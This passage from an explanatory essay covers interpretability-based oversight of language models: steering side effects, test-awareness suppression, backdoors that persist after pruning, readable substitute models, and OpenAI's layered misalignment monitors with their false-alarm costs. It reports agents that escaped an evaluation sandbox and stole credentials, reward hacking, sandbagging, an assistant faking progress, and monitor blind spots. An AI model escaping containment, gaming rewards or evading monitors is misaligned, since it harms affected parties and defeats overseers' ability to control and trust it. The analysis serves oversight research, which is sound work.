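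Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, and the largest side effect on the smallest model exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

Anthropic's random-feature controls can show that a push alone doesn't cause misbehaviour, but they can't show that a meaningful direction changes only the behaviour it is named after. Random directions have a tiny effect, and meaningful ones have far more side effects.

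Side effects are also hard to predict. On one model, steering towards thoroughness increased admissions of uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made answers less thorough. The similarity between two directions is the same whichever one the overseer steers with, so it can't predict both results. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction, which practitioners use as a safety check, also failed to predict how steering would affect refusals. Ong and colleagues developed a forecast based on how activations normally pass from layer to layer. For the major side effects, it correctly predicted in 68 to 78% of cases whether a behaviour would increase or decrease.

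Steering can change a model's behavior much more than it reduces the model's abilities. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, mostly preserved accuracy on standard benchmarks. The main exception was a 3-billion-parameter model, whose performance dropped at some rotation angles. Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6 did not significantly affect its performance on two sets of biology questions, though Anthropic had kept the steering weak enough to avoid garbled output. An overseer who checked only benchmark scores could therefore approve a steered model without noticing that it had become more willing to help with misuse.

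### During tests, after a flag, or permanently

The harm a mistake can do depends heavily on when the overseer intervenes. If researchers suppress a representation only during testing, an error can mislead them, but no user receives answers from the altered model. Anthropic has used this approach on several models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes further suppression tests and reports that steering against "grader awareness" changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks.

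Suppression after a flag affects only some users. At the 1% false-positive rate of the earlier examples, an overseer would steer about 10,000 of a million sessions. If flags were unrelated to the drug-interaction component, they would cover only about 10 of the 1,000 requests that use it. But an anomaly detector flags unusual internal activity, which may include activity in a rarely used component, so in the worst case it would flag all 1,000.

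Anthropic announced a similar practice for a deployed model in June 2026. According to the original system card for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, safeguards would make the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors", or light retraining. The wording doesn't establish that Anthropic actually used steering. The safeguards were also meant to restrict a known use of the model, not to disable an unexplained component.

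Users would not have been told. The original *System Card*, in a passage quoted on Hacker News, estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anyone flagged by mistake would have received worse answers without knowing why, so they could hardly have reported the error.

After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to an older model, as Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower and produce very few false positives, while visible ones take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses.

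Permanently removing a component affects every request that would have used it. The fine-pruning experiments and their successors used research models, and no developer appears to have announced permanently removing an unexplained component from a deployed language model.

Permanent steering in the opposite direction could make a released model always suspect a test. This might improve its conduct but could also lead it to dismiss real emergencies. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to take part in the mining scenario because it thought the scenario was a test, a response that would not have helped the villagers in a real poisoning.

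### Whether removal hides the problem

Removing a component may stop an unwanted behaviour without removing its cause. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied several defences until the triggers rarely worked, then retrained the models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The attack success rate rose again to about 82% on average for a pruning method newer than fine-pruning, and to 85% for one of the best fine-tuning methods. Models that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same retraining, so the treated models must have kept part of the mechanism.

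Suppression can also remove a useful warning. Anyone monitoring only the steered Opus 4.6's written output would have concluded that its suspicion that it was being tested had gone.

Some removals do last. When Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored models on images that contained the real trigger but had correct labels, attack success stayed low even after they tried to restore the backdoor. Overseers can also use their retraining experiment to check a repair. If a repaired model learns the bad behaviour much faster than a comparable clean model, some of the mechanism probably remains. Both the repair and the check require examples of the trigger, which an overseer facing an unexplained component doesn't have.

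The objection is weaker when suppression is part of a test, because the aim is then to expose a problem. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praises the Sonnet 4.5 experiment because a simple subtraction made the safety tests informative again without anyone reverse-engineering the model. Trust in such a test should depend on whether suppression brings out the behaviour users would see. Researchers can check this on models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that does this with models trained to act differently under evaluation.

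## Running a readable model in place of the original

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when a model will be used for high-stakes decisions, developers should build one that people can read from the start. She opposed using a black box, a model too complicated for people to follow, and explaining it afterwards. Applied to language models, this is the strictest response to unexplained structure, because somebody would have to understand every part of the model that runs.

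An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. It may mislead people about the case they care about if it disagrees with the original there, and if it agreed on every input, the original would be unnecessary. Rudin warns that relying on such explanations could cause catastrophic harm, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision where a readable model could replace the black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) restates the case and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model. It also questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

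The usual objection to readable models is that they perform worse. When a decision depends on a dozen numbers in a table, a developer can check this by building both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. Developers can't make that comparison for general-purpose assistants, because nobody has built a readable one that matches the best ordinary ones. Using a weaker model also causes harm. If a readable model got 3% of a million medical questions wrong and an ordinary one got 1% wrong, switching to the readable one would produce 20,000 more wrong answers. Tracing these mistakes would help developers fix them later, but it wouldn't help people who had already acted on the wrong answers.

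### Passing GPT-4 through a dictionary

A developer can try to make an existing model more readable by inserting a sparse autoencoder between two of its layers. The next layer then receives the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation. In the three-number example from the first section, that layer would receive (5, 4, 0) instead of (5, 4, 2). The remainder, (0, 0, 2), would have no further effect.

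In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, with an approximation built from a dictionary of 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power.

The company would still pay to run all of GPT-4, plus the autoencoder, but would get predictions only as good as those of a much cheaper model. Most of the network would remain uninterpreted, because the layers before and after the substitution work as they did before. Even at the chosen layer, nobody can label some of the 16 million features. A strict overseer would have to delete those too, which would reduce performance further.

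A larger dictionary would help only up to a point. With 128 features active at a time, the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 levels off at about 18% of the variance unexplained as the dictionary grows. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

Discarding the remainder treats all of it as dangerous, though much of it is probably harmless, and removing it gives every user worse answers. Nor does discarding it reliably remove the danger. If the dictionary has learned a feature for a hidden trigger, the readable model keeps that feature, whether or not anyone has labeled it.

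### What a rise in loss means in training compute

Researchers used to report such substitutions on a scale that made them look much better. They compared the model's loss (its average prediction error) after the substitution with its loss when they set the whole layer to zero:

share of loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with substitute) ÷ (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on this measure. Gao and colleagues consider the measure misleading, because zeroing a layer damages the model's performance so much that even a poor substitute scores well by comparison.

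Suppose that a model's original loss is 2.00 and that zeroing the layer raises it to 12.00. These numbers are invented. A score of 98.2% then means that the substitute has a loss of 2.18, since (12.00 − 2.18) ÷ (12.00 − 2.00) = 0.982. To convert the rise of 0.18 into training compute, assume that loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.05), so that ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Then:

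equivalent compute ÷ actual compute = (2.18 ÷ 2.00)^(−1/0.05) = 1.09^(−20) ≈ 0.18

A substitute that recovers 98.2% of the loss would therefore lose the benefit of more than four-fifths of the training compute. The result depends heavily on the assumed exponent, and with 0.07 instead of 0.05, the equivalent compute would be 29% of the original. But reducing loss at this scale takes so much compute that even a small increase undoes much of the benefit of training.

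Goodfire's pruning of weak neuron activations increased loss by 2.9%. By the same formula, a company that ran the pruned model would lose the benefit of roughly 44% of its training compute, since 1.029^(−20) is about 0.56.

### Anthropic's replacement model and its error nodes

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used a transcoder, which replaces one step of the computation. It receives the same input as one of the model's MLP layers (the ones that contain the neurons) and is trained to produce the same output using a few features from a large dictionary. On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as readable and accurate as sparse autoencoders.

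Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to every MLP layer of a model at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer 3, for example, is:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ list the feature strengths at each layer, and each D is a learned matrix that turns those strengths into a contribution to layer 3. Replacing all the MLP outputs with such predictions gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model.

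With 10 million features, the readable model chose the same next token as the original, an 18-layer research model, on 50% of prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would be higher. Still, if one token in ten were this hard, a 200-token reply would contain 20 of them, and the chance of agreeing on all 20 would be about one in a million. A different token isn't always worse, but the two models would soon be writing different replies.

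The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model that Anthropic studied with the same method. Ameisen and colleagues report that a 30-million-feature transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the research model. This suggests that a full replacement for Haiku would agree with the original less often, because errors in one layer feed into the next.

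To study a particular prompt, they therefore run the original model, measure the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add that difference back as a fixed quantity called an error node. In the three-number example, the error node would be (0, 0, 2). They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and hold them fixed. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

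Error nodes make this version useful for research but unsuitable as a readable substitute. An error node influences later features, but the graph does not show what produced it. Computing the error nodes requires first running the original model on a prompt, and they are valid only for that prompt. An overseer who deployed such a model would therefore still be running the original, including its unexplained parts, with only a partial explanation of it.

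The error nodes can also be most important in the cases an overseer most wants explained. In one test, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Attention also remains unexplained, even in the full replacement model, which runs the original attention layers unchanged. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because B was marked internally as the correct answer. The graph did not show how Haiku worked out that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention.

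Training a transcoder costs little compared with training a language model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes 3,844 hours on an H100 chip, which costs about $11,500 at $3 an hour. The main drawback of running the full replacement would be its worse answers.

### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Because each neuron has only a few connections, a concept is less likely to be spread over many neurons.

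The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other component was frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

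In one task, the model must close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model needs it. When the researchers removed only this circuit, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

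Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability when given the same kind of input. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had yet seen is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than giving it a plausible label.

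The researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple, but each still took about a day of a researcher's work. The components of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. So it can be clear how a circuit does one task even though its components also do other things elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

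The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a 300-token answer costs 0.3 cents from an ordinary model and would cost between 30 cents and 3 dollars from an equally capable sparse model, if one could be built. So far, researchers have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. Gao and colleagues expect efficiency to improve but consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way.

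They propose connecting sparse models to ordinary ones instead. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In a preliminary test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Bridges could help researchers study an ordinary model, but the ordinary model would still answer users.

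### Predictions built from named concepts

The company Guide Labs took a cheaper approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. They first built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or state elections. They then added a module just before the model's output that rebuilds its final activation from three parts: named concepts, concepts that the model found for itself, and a residual. The last step only adds up contributions, so the score of each possible next word splits exactly:

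score of a word = sum of the concepts' contributions + residual

Suppose the word "goal" has a score of 6.0, made up of 3.5 from a sports concept, 1.0 from a news concept, 1.0 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the residual. Setting the sports concept to zero would lower the score to exactly 2.5. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies the same mechanism to a prompt that led the model to write instructions for explosives. The company identified the concepts behind the output and suppressed them without retraining the model.

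Steerling can also estimate which words in the prompt mattered, by replacing each with a blank and measuring the change in the output. This can give misleading results in an ordinary model, because its training text had no blanks. Steerling was trained to predict text with words missing, so blanks are normal inputs for it.

Guide Labs' summary, also called *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), compares Steerling with ordinary open models of similar size:

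| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling | MMLU (broad knowledge exam) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 45.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 65.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 63.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 64.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 65.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling's average is about 6 points below the mean of the other six models. The models differ in training data and methods as well as compute, so the table can't isolate the effect of the concept module. A better test compared models trained with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Those models were much smaller than Steerling. Steerling's loss came within 0.11 of the forecast from smaller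 runs, but by the earlier formula, an error of 0.11 on a loss of 2 corresponds to a roughly threefold difference in compute. The forecast is therefore too imprecise to confirm that the reduction stays small at Steerling's scale.

The small penalty is easier to understand given how little of the model the method makes readable. The concept module contains 4% of the parameters and comes after all the transformer layers. Changing a concept's contribution does change the output, so a forum post titled *Steerling-8B* goes too far when it objects that the model could appear interpretable without the named concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. But the formula doesn't explain why the network activated the concept. If a hidden trigger made the model write insecure code, the concept report might list only "software" and "passwords". Testing the prompt's words might reveal the trigger,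 but only if someone examined that output.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing the concept would affect the output by exactly the predicted amount, even though its name leaves out part of its meaning. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model, and Guide Labs calls it "not a fully transparent model".

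### The same answers for the same reasons

A substitute can copy a model's answers without copying its reasoning. How much this matters depends on which model is answering users.

In the hypothetical case of the model that turns hostile on day 50, a transcoder trained before that day could match the model's outputs without learning the date check. On day 50, the original would attack and the substitute would keep behaving normally. An overseer who had deployed the substitute would be safe from that attack, but one who had read the substitute and then deployed the original would have been falsely reassured.

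There is some evidence that cross-layer transcoders take shortcuts. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, studied a small artificial model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps that gave the same results. The usual training penalty on active features can encourage this, presumably because a shortcut needs fewer features than a chain of steps. The post also gives preliminary evidence of similar differences between transcoders and real language models.

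Ameisen and colleagues found a possible mismatch between the readable model and the original when the original completed the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these into features at the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but if the original relies on the chain, the merged graph describes a process that the original doesn't use.

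Researchers can test for such differences by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, Haiku appeared to work out "Texas" first and then "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the step through Texas, though the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

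The two models agree less well over many such changes. Ameisen and colleagues altered activations in the research model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects still pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer, and replacements with larger dictionaries matched the original slightly less well. A replacement can therefore be a good source of ideas to test on the original, but it is weak evidence that the original is safe.

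When a model is readable from the start, as a weight-sparse network is, the circuits that researchers read are the ones producing its answers, so there is no separate original model for an explanation to misrepresent. The model's answers may differ from those an ordinary model would give.

### Which jobs a readable model could do

No company appears to have announced a product that runs a readable language model in place of an ordinary one. Whether that could change depends largely on what the model is used for.

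Narrow classifiers are the most promising case. A filter that decides whether a message asks for malware has a single output, so its developer can build both a readable version and an ordinary one and measure the difference. At 42 cents per needless check, the figure used earlier, each extra percentage point of false positives would cost about $4,200 per million sessions. Many companies would accept that for a filter whose mistakes they could trace and correct, though it wouldn't help them understand the assistant behind it.

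A readable model could also serve as a fallback, answering only the requests that a detector flags. Out of a million sessions, the detector in the first section's example would send this weaker model about 10,000 harmless ones and 90 bad ones. If the fallback spoiled one harmless answer in ten, at a cost of $50 each, the total would be about $50,000, or roughly $560 for each bad session diverted. Having people check all the flagged sessions would cost about $4,240. The fallback therefore makes most sense when a reply can't wait for a person, or when a bad session could do far more than $560 of damage.

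The fallback also has to be readable in the way that matters for the concern at hand. Steerling-8B could serve as one today, but most of its computation is as hard to follow as any other model's. If the purpose is only to limit what a flagged user can do, an older ordinary model also works, and Anthropic chose one for Fable 5. A readable fallback is more useful when the overseer suspects the main model itself and doesn't want to pass the request to another model that might have the same hidden fault.

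Fully replacing a frontier assistant with a readable model isn't feasible at present. Substituting features at one layer of GPT-4 hurt its performance as much as removing 90% of its training compute would, and weight-sparse networks need hundreds of times too much compute. Concept modules might need little enough compute, but they leave nearly all of the model unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest using their bridged sparse models to explain a frontier model only on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. They think this could support a safety case, though the frontier model would keep running unchanged.

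## OpenAI's activation monitors and the cost of their false alarms

A developer can also leave the original model running and monitor its activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that does this. The system mainly monitors agents, which are models that use software tools and can work for long periods without a person approving each step. OpenAI defines misalignment as conduct that departs from what the company expects, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating an evaluation.

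Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026, in Spanish) reports that OpenAI greatly expanded the monitoring system after an incident in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on an internal research model escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained credentials for its platform. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations.

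### From a cheap probe to a person

OpenAI spends little computing power on most sessions and more on the few that look suspicious. A session can pass through five stages:

1. Activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's activations, look for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them for high recall and accepts extra false alarms in return.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
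3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the first agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for incidents that need a response, and another for behaviour worth studying.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation.
5. A person on OpenAI's security or training team takes over. Top-priority alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes.

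Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

Reinforcement learning runs for frontier models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (2026) gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they miss too much for traffic in which a miss is very serious, or that they flag so much of it that they would save little work. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of every turn, and again whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space.

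If a monitor flags an example during training, OpenAI keeps the example and doesn't change its reward, so a false alarm leads to a needless investigation but doesn't affect what the model learns.

### Why probes miss what nobody has named

Somebody has to decide what a probe should look for. Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the researchers found the relevant direction from simple synthetic code examples, using a method called difference in means. It takes the average activation on examples with the property and subtracts the average on examples without it. The result is a direction d, and the simplest probe scores a new activation h by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up:

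score = h · d

Suppose the average activation is (3, 1, 2) for cheating and (1, 1, 1) for honest work. The difference, d, is then (2, 0, 1), and the activation (5, 4, 2) scores 2 × 5 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 12. The activation (5, 400, 2) also scores 12, even though its middle number is far above either average, because this probe multiplies that number by 0. A detector that measures distance from trusted examples, like those EleutherAI tested, could flag the second activation even if no one had identified what was wrong with it.

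A probe can still respond to more than its training examples. The direction Goodfire found from code was also strongly active on web text about computers designed to be fast only in speed tests, and about an image model that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that its probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by models that read the written reasoning. A probe for cheating may therefore catch new ways to cheat, but there is much less reason to expect it to catch unrelated problems.

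OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. Meanwhile, it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

### What a random 5% would find

Suppose that some problem leaves the probes silent and occurs n times. If the reviewer recognises a share r of the cases it reads, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.05r)^n

| Occurrences per million sessions | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample includes one | Chance of a catch if the reviewer recognises 80% | Chance of a catch if it recognises 20% |
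|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 34% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

On average, the first occurrence to be sampled would be the 20th, and a reviewer that recognised one in five of the sampled cases would make its first catch at the 100th. That delay is tolerable for a bad habit, such as promising work that the model can't do, but not for something that does its damage the first time.

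The reviewer's share is hard to guess for a problem nobody has described. According to NDTV Profit, the reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. These categories are broad, so a language model could recognise many unfamiliar cases that fit one of them, but it could also pass a case that fits none.

Any real problems the reviewer caught would also be far outnumbered by false flags. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions, a sample of 50,000 would produce about 2,500 false flags. A problem that occurs 100 times per million sessions would appear about five times in that sample, and the reviewer would catch four of those if it recognized 80% of them. Somebody would then have to notice that those four had something in common. OpenAI has automated alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find such patterns.

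OpenAI can also use the sample to estimate what the probes miss. Each confirmed case represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, so four cases suggest about 80, although sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 200. If the reviewer missed nothing and found no cases in 50,000 sessions, the true rate would probably be below 60 per million. Even then, the probes could be missing more than half of the 100 bad sessions in the earlier examples.

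Sampling can also be targeted. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had OpenAI's reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Without being told which faults to look for, the models found an assistant that kept inventing progress on work it wasn't doing, and a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as random ones to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The method suits chatbots better than agents, which may work for hours without a user present to react.

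### Error rates of comparable systems

OpenAI's post gives no detection rates. The nearest comparison is Goodfire's monitor for reward hacking, which reportedly caught about 93% of cases in one test with a false-positive rate of 5.5%, and 94% in another with a rate of 8.7%.

Whether those rates are good enough depends on how common bad sessions are. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs in tests of three open models on three agent benchmarks. At 50%, 94% of the alerts from a monitor with the first pair of rates would be real. With 100 bad sessions in a million, the same monitor would catch 93 of them and raise about 55,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 590 would be real. With the second pair of rates, about one in 930 would be real.

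Monitors that read transcripts do about as well. METR (2025), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 transcripts of agents running on 21 models. When the best monitors could read the model's reasoning where it was available, they caught 80 to 90% of the runs that involved reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), at a 5% false-positive rate. METR expects about 6% of the labels in one part of the collection to be wrong. That many errors make it hard to measure a false-positive rate of 1% or less, because many apparent false alarms could be labeling mistakes.

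Anthropic's self-assessment method, which doesn't read activations, reportedly catches 94% of high-priority cases at a 1% false-positive rate. These systems were tested differently and on different kinds of bad behaviour, so comparing their figures doesn't show which is better. But the figures suggest that a developer can get a fairly low false-positive rate without reading the model's activations.

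Probes need so little computation that developers can run them on everything. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic uses them to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. Google has deployed them in Gemini to detect misuse. To be reliable on unfamiliar traffic, a probe must work on long inputs and be trained on varied examples. Pairing a probe with a prompted language model gives the best accuracy and adds little computation. Because these probes are for misuse, their developers can list in advance much of what they want to catch, whereas an overseer worried about unexplained structure has no such list.

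### Two detectors in a row

In a cascade, the second detector examines only what the first one flags. If the first has recall r₁ and false-positive rate f₁, the second has r₂ and f₂, and their errors are independent, then:

combined recall = r₁ × r₂

combined false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

The table applies this to a million sessions, 100 of them bad. It uses the first pair of Goodfire rates for the probes. For the transcript reviewer, it uses 85% recall at a 5% false-positive rate, the middle of METR's range.

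| System | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes alone | 93 | 54,995 | 0.2% |
| Transcript reviewer alone | 85 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Self-assessment alone, at Anthropic's rates | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probes, then transcript reviewer | 79 | 2,750 | 2.8% |
| Probes, then self-assessment | 87 | 550 | 14% |

Two mediocre detectors together raise far fewer false alarms than either does alone, and miss only a modest share of the bad sessions. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes that their errors are independent, which is unlikely. The probes and the reviewer may both flag an authorised security test, for example, because it resembles an attack. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless sessions that the probes had already flagged, instead of 5%, the cascade would raise about 16,500 false alarms instead of 2,750.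 This is a good argument for OpenAI's check against network logs, since a stage that uses different evidence is less likely to repeat the earlier mistakes.

The probes in this example leave about 945,000 sessions unflagged, and the random sample takes 5% of those, or about 47,000. The reviewer would wrongly flag about 2,360 of them, nearly doubling the false alarms that reach the investigating agent. On average, the sample would recover only 0.3 of the seven bad sessions that the probes missed. It is therefore almost worthless against the kinds of problem that the probes can already detect, and OpenAI uses it entirely as a safeguard against other kinds.

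### The price of an alert

If the reviewer model costs 2 cents per session and the investigating agent costs a dollar per case, sending all million sessions to the reviewer would cost $20,000, and investigating its 50,000 false alarms would cost another $50,000. If the probes screen the sessions first, the reviewer would read about 102,000 sessions, including the random sample, and raise about 5,100 false alarms, for a total cost of roughly $7,200.

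The probes would therefore save about $63,000 per million sessions but miss nearly six bad sessions that the reviewer would have caught, or about $11,000 saved for each one missed. They are worth using where a missed session does less than about $11,000 in damage. An agent that breaks out of a training environment could easily do more, which would be a sound reason to send that traffic straight to the reviewer, regardless of what "sensitivity" meant.

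Goodfire considers it prohibitively expensive to have a language model judge everything, and points out that Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. At 2 cents each, judging all of them once would cost $9.6 million.

Human review costs much more than model review. The 42 cents used earlier was the price of a quick check in customer service. Someone who has to work out whether an agent broke into a server might need 15 minutes, which costs $25 at an assumed $100 an hour. Checking the probes' 55,000 false alarms by hand would take about 13,700 hours and cost nearly $1.4 million. Checking the 5,100 that remain after the reviewer's check would take about 1,300 hours. If the investigating agent correctly dismissed 95% of those, about 256 would be left, which would take about 64 hours to check.

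Those 64 hours would be manageable, but the alerts would arrive at all hours. If the million sessions took place over a week, 256 false alarms would mean about 37 a day. Alerts would wake the person on call roughly every 40 minutes through an eight-hour night, and nearly all of them would be false.

Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from using round-the-clock paging for all traffic. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other alerts page people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

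This is the most concrete evidence available of the problems false alarms cause in a deployed system. The July incident began in an evaluation, not in training. Under the current rules, an alert about a similar escape at 6 p.m. on a Friday might page nobody until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. In OpenAI's reconstruction of the July incident, a correct alert came a little over 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. On that timeline, the page would come after the breach unless an automatic pause stopped the agents. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then interrupt someone's work without waking anyone.

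Outside the company, more of the burden of false alarms falls on users. OpenAI runs a version of the system on some external use of its most capable models, but doesn't routinely send those cases to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. At the combined false-positive rate in the table, the system would pause 2,750 harmless sessions per million. If each pause took five minutes of the user's time, the total would be about 230 hours. Pausing on the probes' alarms alone would take up about 4,600 hours.

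Users also get tired of alarms. If one alert in 36 is real, a user who sees a pause every week would wait more than eight months, on average, for a real one, and would probably have learned to click "continue" by then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier monitor of this kind, for an internal model that works unattended for very long periods. The monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could resume the work if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative, then kept tuning it to interrupt users less.

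### What the monitors found and missed

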